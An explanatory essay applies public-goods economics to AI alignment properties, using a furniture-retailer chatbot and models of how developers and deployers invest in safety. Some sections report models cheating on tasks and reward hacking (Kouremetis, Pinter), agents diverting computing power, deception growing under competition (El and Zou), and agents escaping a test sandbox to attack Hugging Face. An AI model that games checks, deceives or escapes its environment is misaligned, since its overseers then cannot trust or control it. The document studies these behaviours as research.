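# Which AI alignment properties markets supply and which they neglect: private goods, public goods and the policies that fit each

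## What makes an alignment property a private good or a public good?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave in ways that serve people's interests. An alignment property is a feature of a system's behaviour that serves those interests, such as honesty or a refusal to help with crime. Most AI systems come from companies that sell them, and a company has more reason to build in a property when somebody will pay for it. The economic theory of private and public goods explains which goods people will pay for and which goods everyone wants but few will fund. It applies to each alignment property separately.

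A furniture retailer, for example, puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot follows the retailer's instructions, so it offers refunds only within thirty days. It tells customers the truth, including that the extended warranty on a bookshelf is rarely worth buying. When a man asks it to work out from photographs where his former partner lives, it refuses. The retailer also lets it post on a public home-repair forum, where it answers occasional questions and does not flood the forum with junk.

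The retailer gains from the obedience. Customers gain from the honesty, which loses the retailer a warranty sale but may earn it some trust. The former partner gains from the refusal but will probably never hear of it. Everyone who reads the forum gains a little from the restraint, including people who will never be the retailer's customers.

The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the firm that uses the model in its own product or operations, here the retailer. Some companies are both. The user is the person who talks to the system or acts on its output. A third party is anyone affected by the system who doesn't sell, buy or use it, like the former partner and most of the forum's readers. Developers and deployers are worth distinguishing because their incentives can differ, as they do in the supply chain modeled in *Market Incentives for AI Safety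 Investment* (Tsoy, 2026).

### Four kinds of good

A good is excludable if its supplier can stop people who have not paid from benefiting from it. It is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good. The everyday examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), and the last column returns to the chatbot.

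| Kind of good | Excludable? | Rival? | Everyday example | Example around the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve | An engineer's afternoon spent fitting the chatbot to the refund rules |
| Club | Yes | No | A satellite network | The trained model, which thousands of deployers can rent at once |
| Common-pool | No | Yes | Ocean fish stocks | The hours of the forum's volunteer moderators |
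| Public | No | No | A stable climate | An open forum free of machine-written junk |

Software is a poor fit for the category of private goods, because one retailer's use of a model takes almost nothing from another's. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) classifies language models as mixed public goods, non-rival in use and partly excludable. Strictly speaking, then, even obedience to the deployer is a club good. A market can still supply it, because the developer can charge for access and cut off anyone who does not pay. So it does little harm to call a property private whenever its benefit goes to the party that pays for it and the seller can withhold it from others.

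The forum appears in two rows because it involves two kinds of good. Its moderators' limited time is a common-pool resource, since every junk post uses some of it up and an open forum cannot easily keep posters out. The clean pages that result from everyone's restraint are a public good, because they are as useful to the ten-thousandth reader as to the first.

None of these boundaries is sharp. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* traces the modern theory to two short papers by Paul Samuelson, from 1954 and 1955, and credits the now standard definition, non-rival and non-excludable, to Richard Musgrave. Critics immediately objected that highways, hospitals and police protection fit neither of Samuelson's two categories, and he conceded that he had described two poles and that most of what governments do is a blend. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (1968) goes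 further, arguing that no good fits the pure definition exactly and that the analyst has to choose the unit with care. A fire station is equally available to the whole town, but it is worth more to the family next door than to a family across the river. Similarly, when a developer tests its model's refusals mainly in English, the work is worth more to English speakers than to people who use the model in other languages.

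### How much of a public good is enough

Samuelson's 1954 condition states how much of a public good a society should produce. Add up what one more unit would be worth to every person who enjoys it, and keep producing until that sum has fallen to the cost of one more unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, n is the number of people and MC is the marginal cost. The benefits are added because everybody enjoys the same unit. If the sum were above the cost, the group could buy another unit with each member paying less than they gain. A loaf of bread feeds one person, so each buyer compares only their own benefit with the cost.

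The derivation is short. Let two people have utilities U₁(x₁, G) and U₂(x₂, G), where x₁ and x₂ are their separate amounts of a private good and G is the amount of the public good they share. Now make the first person as well off as possible while holding the second person's utility fixed, within the limits of what the economy can produce. Each person's private good appears in one utility function only. G appears in both, so the condition for the best G contains a term from each person, and dividing through by the conditions for the private good gives

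MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MRT

The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is how much of the private good a person would give up for a little more of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is how much of the private good the economy has to give up to produce that extra amount. This is the condition above with benefits and costs measured in units of the private good.

Suppose the retailer could pay $10,000 for one more week of engineering to improve the chatbot's posting habits. The work would save each of the forum's 20,000 readers $2 worth of time and spare the retailer $1,000 worth of bad publicity. The total benefit would be $41,000, so the work is worth doing, but the retailer would receive only $1,000 of that and so doesn't pay for it. Its capture share, the fraction of the total benefit that returns to the firm paying, is about 2.4%.

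Samuelson was pessimistic about having the readers pay instead. Each reader does best by free-riding, that is, understating what a clean forum is worth and letting the others fund it. If enough readers do this, the money is not raised. As Hammond recounts, Samuelson thought that a best allocation exists but that neither the market nor voluntary contributions would reach it.

### One victim or everyone

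An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation* (Freeman, 1984) quotes William Baumol and Wallace Oates's textbook definition, which emphasizes that other people choose something that affects your welfare without paying particular attention to you. The stalker's request fits this definition because the developer and the retailer decide how hard the chatbot is to misuse, and the former partner has no say.

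Suppose a week of work on refusals also costs $10,000 and spares the woman a harm she would give $41,000 to avoid. In Samuelson's sum, her entry is $41,000 and everyone else's is zero. Buchanan noticed that every private good looks like this, a single positive value with "a string of zeros" added to it. The market supplies bread well because the positive value belongs to the buyer. Here it belongs to someone who has no dealings with the retailer, so the retailer has as little reason to pay for the refusal as for the clean forum, which is worth the same amount. Nobody is free-riding, though, because only one person bears the loss, and if she learns what happened she can complain, bargain or sue.

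Much of the discussion of safety as a public good overlooks this difference. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, roughly defined a public good as a desirable good that private companies are likely to undersupply. That definition makes the claim that markets undersupply public goods true by definition, so the claim predicts nothing. It would also cover protection for the stalker's victim and any product that a monopolist keeps scarce. Blomquist and colleagues give the textbook definition and then count the "basic safety and reliability" of AI systems among the fundamental public goods, beside clean air, though they acknowledge that many of the tools for making AI safe are excludable or rival. But much of a chatbot's reliability is worth money to the retailer that runs it, and the retailer can pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* begins its passage on market failures with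 harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a few lines later gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where each victim is a particular person.

Environmental economists had a version of this argument decades ago. Freeman showed that the efficient pricing is the same for private externalities, where harm that lands on one person leaves less to land on others, and public ones, where everyone suffers the same harm at once. Baumol and Oates, who drew this distinction, had thought that the polluter should be taxed in both cases but that victims should be compensated only where the externality was private. Freeman's example was acid rain. Sulphur that falls on one farm does not fall on the next, but the farmer cannot choose how much arrives, so compensation does not change the amount. The efficient tax on the polluter is the sum of the marginal damage to everyone, as it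 is for a public externality.

Freeman is right about the size of the charge, and the same reasoning applies here, so the retailer should face $41,000 in both of the invented cases. The distinction matters for who can demand payment. Freeman noted that if one could trace each unit of pollution from its source to its recipient, property rights and bargaining between the two might work, although the number of people involved and the cost of striking deals would usually get in the way. A single victim requires few deals, but when 20,000 readers have lost $2 each, none of them will bother to bargain.

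A chatbot that refuses to help stalkers protects everyone who might one day be stalked, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. In this respect the refusal resembles a police patrol, which is close to a public good. But Buchanan's advice about choosing the unit applies here, because a general policy of refusing stalkers and a single refusal that protected a particular woman are different goods. The single refusal is usually the more useful unit for choosing a remedy. If a firm expects to pay the people it injures, it has a reason to adopt the general policy beforehand, which also protects other potential victims. This remedy is unavailable when the harm has no particular victim.

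There is also no sharp line between harm to one victim and harm to everyone. According to the 1970 article *Private Good, Externality, Public Good*, the welfare conditions for private goods and for public goods are both special cases of the conditions for an externality, so the two kinds of good are the ends of one range. A leak of ten thousand customers' records lies somewhere in the middle, because the victims can be identified but each loses rather little.

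### What the customer cannot see

The chatbot's honesty raises a different problem. The customer is a party to the transaction, benefits from honest advice and would presumably pay something for it, but may be unable to tell it from dishonest advice.

Economists class goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, after using it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. In the usual example, car repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or only a minor repair.

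Some evidence supports this worry. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the theory, cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. But the paper's own model shows that a market can keep experts honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike. Diagnosis and repair must be much cheaper from one expert than from two, so that the customer in effect stays with whoever makes the diagnosis. And either the customer must be able to verify what the expert did, or the law must make the expert liable for doing too little.

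A chatbot that sells warranties is in the same position as the mechanic. A customer who buys a warranty and never claims on it can't tell whether the advice was bad or the bookshelf just happened not to break. Customers also differ, since some really do damage their furniture more often. Unlike the car owner, they can get a second opinion from another chatbot for almost nothing, but this helps only if that chatbot is honest. So the market can undersupply honesty even when it is a private good.

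### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes the best-known distinction between types of alignment based on whose interests they serve. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, which take into account the interests of everyone the system affects. Korinek and Balwit made this distinction because many standard definitions of alignment refer to "our" values, or what "we" want, without specifying who "we" are.

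Direct alignment requires the operator to work out the goal, convey it to the system, and get the system to carry it out, and it can fail at any of these steps. In one example, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night, and it wakes his boss instead of calling his brother. In another, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the program picks up the bias anyway through names, addresses and schools. In an example of social failure, Mark's recommendation model keeps people engaged on a social network, as he intended, but also makes them more politically polarised. He learns of this and does not change course.

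Direct and social alignment differ mainly in how they treat externalities. A socially aligned system can still impose externalities, as long as someone weighs them as society would. Korinek and Balwit point out that companies regularly harm their competitors with society's approval. They also acknowledge that society often has no settled view, so social preferences rank only some of the choices a system might face. They expect social alignment to be harder to achieve than direct alignment, because a system's creator mainly wants it to do what the creator had in mind.

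That expectation is generally right, but the two categories are wide. Mark, for instance, appears in their paper twice. In the second version he is dismayed by the polarisation, so the same model with the same effects becomes a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. That classification makes sense to an engineer looking for the mistake, but it is less useful for predicting what a market will supply. In both versions, everyone gains from a less polarised public, and Mark's company collects very little of that gain. In Ted's case, the bias harms particular people outside the firm, the rejected applicants, but Ted also wants it gone, so the same repair serves him and them.

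Korinek and Balwit have no separate category for the user. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note in a footnote that these can be different parties. For the furniture chatbot, they are at least two companies, and the customer typing the question is neither of them. Korinek and Balwit therefore count a system that tricks consumers into buying things as one that imposes externalities. But the customer is a party to the sale. The problem is that they could not see what they were getting, and a remedy that lets them see it may work where a tax would not address the problem.

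Social alignment also groups the former partner with the forum's readers, although she could sue the retailer and they could not sensibly do so. Korinek and Balwit divide social alignment into group, country and world levels, but these reflect how many people have to agree on a norm. Sorting by property depends on who benefits from each property and whether anyone can exclude them from that benefit.

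This approach also leaves out who gains and who loses. Korinek and Balwit include lost jobs and lower wages among the externalities of AI, and correctly label them pecuniary, meaning that they work through prices. The standard definition of an externality excludes such effects in order to focus on efficiency rather than distribution, as an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking explains. If the retailer's chatbot replaces its call centre, the staff lose wages that the owners keep or pass on to customers as lower prices. Samuelson's sum may well favour the chatbot, but it doesn't determine whether anyone owes the staff compensation.

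## How is a property sorted, and what does the sorting predict?

Five questions are enough to place an alignment property and to guess how well a market will supply it:

1. Who gains from it?
2. Can those people see whether a system has it?
3. Can they pay for it, or take their business elsewhere?
4. Does it cost the deployer sales?
5. If its absence harms someone, can that person trace the harm to its source?

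Who benefits from a property matters most, because it determines whether a firm can charge for the benefit. A firm can charge for the furniture chatbot's obedience, but not for its refusal to help a stalker.

People can reward a property only if they can recognise it, and developers know much that buyers do not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often do not disclose their training data or the results of their internal tests. Public test scores do not always provide the missing information. In one study described in the report, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

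People who can observe a property have little influence over it if they aren't paying customers. The home-repair forum's readers easily recognise junk posts, but they buy nothing from the retailer, so they have no business to withdraw. Some users are in a similar position, such as a tenant who has to report repairs through the landlord's chatbot and won't move house just because its answers are evasive.

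A property is sorted partly by its effect on sales, because it can hurt the firm that supplies it, as when the firm's chatbot talks a customer out of buying a warranty. It is also sorted by whether harm can be traced to the firm, which determines whether a victim can demand payment.

### Nine properties

The table applies the questions to nine properties and uses "outsiders" to mean third parties. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message or web page that it reads. A system homogenises output when it gives many people similar text or ideas, which makes the total less varied even if each piece is good.

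| Property | Who gains? | Can they see it? | Can they pay or switch? | Does it cost sales? | Is harm traceable? | Policies that may fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Deployer | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary contracts |
| Resisting hijacking of the deployer's agent | Deployer, sometimes its customers | Partly, through tests and incidents | Yes | No | Often | Contracts, incident reporting |
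| Honesty to users | Users | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Independent testing, disclosure |
| Not manipulating users | Users | Rarely | In principle | Often | Sometimes | Consumer protection law |
| Not manipulating outsiders | Voters, readers, people the agent deals with | Rarely | No | Often | Sometimes | Liability, fines |
| Misuse resistance | Potential victims | No | No | Slightly | Often, if there is a particular victim | Liability, required safeguards |
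| Not homogenising output | Everyone | Only across many outputs | No | Hardly | No | Public research funding |
| Not burdening shared resources | Everyone who relies on the resource | Yes | No | Sometimes | Partly | Usage fees, shared rules |
| Staying under human control | The owner and everyone else | Partly | Only the owner | Not directly | Partly | Required testing, licensing |

These judgements apply to typical cases and can change with the deployer's line of business. For example, a rule against manipulating users would cost an online casino far more than it would cost a tax office.

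The rows are separate because a system can have one property without another. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. An outside tester posed to the version in between as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. It suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them, with reasons for each. This version followed instructions very well but had almost no misuse resistance.

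An earlier, simpler sorting by Guest and colleagues separates alignment work that makes systems more useful, which companies already have strong reasons to fund, from work that reduces the risk of accidents and misuse, which companies are more likely to neglect. On this view, governments and foundations should fund the work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. That is sound advice for spending a fixed budget, but the "useful" category is too broad. It includes honest advice, which is useful to the customer but is a credence good, so the retailer may have little reason to supply it.

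Staying under human control is the hardest property to sort, because its benefit is partly private. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises the agent's score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Capacity used on the unauthorised task earns the firm nothing, so the firm bears part of the loss.

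Market prices also restrain the agent in this model. Useful AI work and human labour complement each other, so when agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Pinter assumes that the agent's objective includes the firm's profit as well as the score, so the agent returns some capacity to useful work.

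But diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. One firm barely affects that probability, so each investor takes it as given, and in the simplest version of the model firms can install too much AI capacity as a result. The prospect of the loss also makes the agents worse, because the loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. Checking the agents more closely helps, but if all firms do it, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable and some of the improvement disappears.

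Pinter estimated the size of these effects with parameter values that language models suggested, so the paper's finding that diversion is currently low carries little weight. Its division of the loss between the owner and others is more useful. An owner will pay to stop an agent from wasting its computing budget, but will pay too little to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm others.

### How large is the shortfall?

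A simple model turns the capture share into a prediction about effort. Let x be the effort a firm puts into a property, B√x the total benefit to everyone and cx the cost. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since doubling the benefit takes four times the effort. A firm with capture share s receives only sB√x, so it chooses x to maximise

sB√x − cx

At the best x, one more unit of effort brings the firm exactly what it costs:

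sB / (2√x) = c, which gives x = (sB/2c)²

Setting s = 1 counts the whole benefit and gives the best choice for society, x = (B/2c)². The firm chooses s² times that amount. Substituting both choices into total benefit minus total cost shows that the firm's choice produces a fraction 2s − s² of the maximum net benefit.

| Capture share | Effort, as a share of the ideal | Net benefit, as a share of the maximum |
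|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% |

As the share of the benefit that a firm captures falls, its effort falls much faster. Society's loss is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in effort, because the first units of effort do the most good. A firm that captures nine-tenths of the benefit makes a fifth less effort than it should, but society loses only 1% of what it could have gained. If the firm captures only a hundredth of the benefit, society loses nearly all of that potential gain.

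The exact percentages depend on the square-root benefit curve. If the benefit is Bxᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the ratio becomes s^(1/(1 − a)). A firm with a capture share of 0.5 then does 42% of the ideal amount when a is 0.2 and 3% when a is 0.8. On some other curves, even the first unit of effort brings a limited benefit, so a firm with a low capture share does nothing.

The ranking is more reliable, because on any curve with diminishing returns, a firm with a higher capture share does at least as much as a firm with a lower one, provided both face the same curve. The ranking can reverse if the curves differ. For example, a property with a capture share of 0.5 and a = 0.8 gets 3% of the ideal effort, while one with a capture share of 0.1 and a = 0.2 gets 6%. So a large difference in capture share is good evidence about which property a market will neglect more, but a small difference is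 not.

When the developer and the deployer are different companies, they split the benefit. Suppose the retailer, as deployer, captures 90% of the benefit of some training, and the developer gets half of that through its fee. The developer's capture share is then 45%, and it does about 20% of the ideal amount of work, although the retailer wants nearly all of it done.

A low capture share also affects whether a company deploys a system at all. Guest and colleagues call one result the "dangerous valley". Suppose a clumsy chatbot would cost the retailer $5,000 a month in botched refunds, so the retailer leaves it switched off. The developer then makes it better at following instructions, and it would now earn the retailer $5,000 a month while doing $20,000 a month in damage to outsiders. The retailer switches it on, which leaves society $15,000 a month worse off than when the chatbot was off.

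### When the firm loses by behaving well

The capture share can be negative. Suppose the retailer charges $60 for a warranty that the customer will never use and spends $20 administering it. Honest advice saves the customer $60 and costs the retailer its $40 profit. Society saves the $20 that would have been spent on administration, so the retailer's capture share is −40/20, or −2.

The s² formula does not apply when the capture share is negative, because squaring removes the minus sign. A firm with a negative share does best by putting no effort into the property. If it can work against the property, by training the chatbot to push warranties harder, it has a reason to spend money doing so.

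*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows how this might happen without anyone intending it. The researchers had two small open models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, write sales pitches for electronics. A language model playing customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers retrained the two models on the winners. Another model then checked the pitches against the real product descriptions. The researchers ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts, and told the models throughout to stay truthful.

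The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training the Llama model. With the method that produced the 14.0% rise, the retrained model won about 56% of contests against its earlier version, while the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In 925 comparisons judged by people instead of simulated customers, the retrained model's pitches also won 56% of the time. This confirms the gain in appeal but does not show that the false claims caused it.

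The results for Qwen weaken the case for a causal link. Its sales barely changed, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43% with one training method. On social media, Qwen gained more engagement and its disinformation nearly tripled, to 4.79% of posts. Llama also gained more engagement, but its disinformation fell. Competition for attention therefore increased deception in most of the tests, but deception did not always bring more sales or engagement.

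El and Zou write that the harm from such behaviour usually falls on the public rather than on the organisations that deploy the systems. This fits the posts and election messages better than the sales pitches, which harm customers. Customers who are cheated can at least stop buying, an option that voters who believe a false post don't have.

### When an externality changes nothing

A low capture share can also make a problem look larger than it is. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, argued that an effect on outsiders gives a reason to intervene only when changing the behaviour behind it could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. They called such an externality Pareto-relevant, and concluded that observing an externality does not by itself justify intervening.

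The economics blog Knowledge Problem explains when an externality is relevant with the example of a keen gardener whose flowers delight the whole street. A grateful neighbour offers the gardener $20. If the gardener plants more flowers in response, the externality was relevant, because a further gain was still available. If the gardener already has as many flowers as anyone could want and just keeps the money, the externality was irrelevant, and the payment only transferred $20 from one person to the other.

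Whether the market underprovides an AI property depends on what outsiders would gain from the next unit of work on it. Suppose a retailer fears that a hijacked AI agent will give away refunds, and hardens the agent until known attacks fail. The same work prevents hijackers from using the agent to send spam to strangers. The strangers may receive most of the total benefit, and the retailer only a small share. But if further hardening would stop no more spam, the strangers would gain nothing from it, so the market has not underprovided it.

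The square-root model rules this case out because outsiders in it always gain something from the next unit. That assumption is reasonable for restraint on the forum, where readers keep benefiting from more restraint long after the retailer stops. It is less reasonable for resistance to hijacking, because a bank that rents the same model may demand far more protection than the retailer would, and the developer may find it simplest to give both of them the improved model.

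### Market failure in the *International AI Safety Report*

Bengio and colleagues treat market failure as one of four obstacles to managing AI risks, along with gaps in scientific knowledge, developers' private information, and slow or poorly coordinated institutions. They start with externalities, which give private companies less reason to invest in prevention, especially when the harm is hard to trace.

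A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and countries face a similar choice when they see AI as strategically important. In the model above, this competitive pressure raises the cost of effort rather than changing the capture share, because each extra week of testing becomes more expensive. It can therefore reduce even properties that customers value.

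Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can correct the problem. Victims can already sue under several branches of law, but a harm may be hard to trace to a particular design choice. The developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user may also share responsibility. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that the harm may exceed what a developer could pay. They expect market incentives to produce too little safety without regulation.

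*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, treating companies as counting only the immediate benefits of deployment and leaving the risk of misalignment to society. This amounts to a capture share of zero for all work to reduce that risk, which is too low for several rows of the table. For example, a retailer whose agent ignores its instructions loses money straight away.

Some evidence fits poorly with a sorting based on capture shares. Twelve companies published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues find that these concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery, although its victims are easier to identify and may be able to sue. A framework is a promise, not a measure of effort, and evidence on whether companies keep such promises is limited. Still, the frameworks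 suggest that companies don't always give the most attention to traceable harms.

### Three predictions

Competition should improve properties that deployers can see and profit from. Tsoy supports this with a model in which one developer supplies several competing firms. The developer decides how much safety training to do, each firm bargains over its fee, and the firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers. Firms can lose money from accidents, such as when a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its work through the fees.

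Tsoy assumes that deployers pay for accidents and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to the top of the table but not the bottom. The prediction fails if instruction-following or resistance to hijacking stagnates while deployers can compare and choose among several suppliers.

Properties hidden from the buyer should improve only where somebody measures them. A trusted score lets buyers compare systems and gives developers something to compete on. But good measurement is in short supply. Anyone can use a benchmark once it is public, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models its builder as receiving only a fraction of its value, much like a firm with a capture share below 1. Tests also become more expensive as AI systems improve, because the questions must get harder. Honesty should therefore improve quickly on whatever the popular tests cover and more slowly elsewhere. Equal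 progress on measured and unmeasured kinds of honesty would count against this prediction.

Properties that protect outsiders should improve when they become cheaper to provide or when firms expect to be liable for harm. If the cost of effort falls to a tenth, the square-root model implies a hundredfold increase in effort. A firm with a capture share of 0.1 would then do as much as was ideal for society at the old cost. The ideal amount would also rise a hundredfold, so the firm would still do only 1% of it, but outsiders would be much better protected. Liability raises the capture share. If a firm with a share of 0.01 comes to expect to pay for half the harm it fails to prevent, its share rises to about 0.5, and its effort rises from almost none to about a quarter of the ideal.

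Lower costs will not help where the capture share is negative. A firm that profits from misleading voters will not stop because honesty has become cheaper, so only the law or some other penalty should make a difference in such cases. Testing the prediction also requires looking at when improvements happen, because a firm may protect outsiders as a by-product of work it does for its customers. The capture share would be a poor guide to what firms do if misuse resistance improved steadily for years while its cost and the legal risk stayed the same and customers had no use for the same work.

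## Which properties do the firms that deploy AI already pay for?

Suppose the furniture retailer puts an AI agent in charge of complaints and judges it by how many it closes. An agent that closes complaints without solving them scores well and leaves the retailer with angry customers. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work. The retailer bears most of the loss, as it does when an agent is unreliable or ignores instructions. If markets supply any alignment properties well, they should supply reliability, instruction-following and honest work on assigned tasks.

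### Why competing deployers pay for safety

In Tsoy's model, competing deployers such as travel agencies add their own safety training to what the developer has already done. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer trains on and k is the amount the deployer adds. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of accident costs, and β sets how fast those costs fall as data accumulate. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data fit a travel agency's problems less well than the agency's own data do.

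Each deployer adds safety data until the last example saves as much in accident costs as it costs to collect. This sets the deployer's target for total safety data, and it supplies whatever the developer has not. If the developer supplies more, the deployers supply correspondingly less, so the total stays at the target until the developer's data alone exceeds it.

Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five deployers sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in accident costs that earns one of them $3.50 takes 50 cents of profit from each of its four rivals. The industry therefore gains only $1.50. A deployer acting alone ignores its rivals' losses, so when β is 1, it sets a target about 53% higher than a cartel would.

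That is not necessarily too much safety for society. In the same example, customers gain $2.25 from lower prices, which brings the total benefit to $3.75, slightly more than the benefit the deployer counts. If the products were closer substitutes, the benefit deployers count could exceed even this total. But that total leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so what looks like too much safety may not be. Competition also weakens the incentive to spend on training, because each additional rival takes sales from the others.

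The developer pays for training before it bargains with the deployers over fees, so the fee divides the gain from using the model without regard to what the training cost. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5. While the deployers are still adding data of their own, the developer supplies only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. This follows from the s² rule with a capture share of one half. Charging by the amount of text processed makes the shortfall worse, because it raises the cost of every sale. In the five-firm example, the developer then supplies only about 18%.

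The deployers would together pay the developer to do more training, but each bargains separately. With enough deployers, the developer may train so much that the deployers add no training of their own. It then collects half of what each deployer gains, including what that deployer takes from its rivals. Half of a deployer's $3.50 gain is $1.75, which is more than the industry's gain of $1.50, so the developer can end up training more than the industry would want.

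All of this concerns errors that become steadily rarer with more data, not the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out.

### Minimum standards

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers' finished products has no effect if it is below the target they have already chosen. A higher standard makes deployers add data, and the developer contributes at least as much as before. If the standard applies to the developer instead, deployers reduce their own training, so total safety rises only once the developer's contribution exceeds the deployers' target. A moderate standard on the developer can still raise the industry's profit, because it secures training that the deployers could not buy separately. A very strict one may lead deployers to do without AI or drive the developer out of the market.

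Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard for deployers can make the final product less safe. In their simplest model, a developer and a deployer agree on how to share revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer raises it further. In the worked example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

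Suppose the developer and the deployer share revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.50, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a law requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing, because the deployer will still meet the requirement alone, spending 0.240 to earn 0.245. The developer also receives 0.245 and spends nothing. Safety falls to 0.49, and the deployer's profit falls to about 0.005.

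The fall in safety is small only because the standard is close to the original level. If the equal split stays fixed, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 also reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. If the standard is below 0.375, the developer prefers to continue as before.

Standards for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A promise alone would not achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer could earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. The law makes the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

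Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost curves and to their simpler treatment of bargaining and competition. The most important difference seems to be how a deployer reacts when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount whatever it receives, so a developer that does less lowers both the final level of safety and its own revenue. The law removes this penalty by requiring the deployer to make up the shortfall, which Tsoy's deployers do even without the law. Laufer and colleagues also fix the revenue share before anyone invests, so a developer that does less keeps the same percentage, whereas Tsoy's developer has to negotiate its fee after it has built the worse model.

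The risk of regulating only deployers therefore depends partly on how well they can repair a poor model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the simplest repair, which is to tell the model not to cheat. In the study, 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Instructions made four models cheat more. Deployers can evidently reduce cheating a good deal themselves, but for some models instructions are a poor substitute for better training.

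### Agents that divert their owner's computing power

Cheating also uses up computing power that the deployer has paid for, which is the loss that Pinter models. An agent with computing capacity A diverts an amount b to its unauthorised task and leaves a = A − b for useful work. It chooses b to maximise

m × profit(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

The second term is the agent's score from the unauthorised task. The parameter ψ measures how much the agent values that score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The factor m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of an economy-wide loss.

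Diversion makes useful computing scarcer, and so more profitable at the margin. With the parameters Pinter uses to illustrate the model, diverting half of all capacity makes the last unit of useful work 74% more profitable than with no diversion. The increase would be 59% if wages stayed fixed, and the rest comes from the fall in wages. This higher profit restrains the agent from diverting more only if the agent values profit. Pinter suggests that it might, because the firm's revenue pays for its computing, but an agent that cared only about its test scores would ignore prices.

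The chance of a common loss weakens the restraint, because agents that expect such a loss have less reason to do useful work. They divert more, which makes the loss more likely. If total diversion is X, the chance of the loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. In one of Pinter's examples, from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

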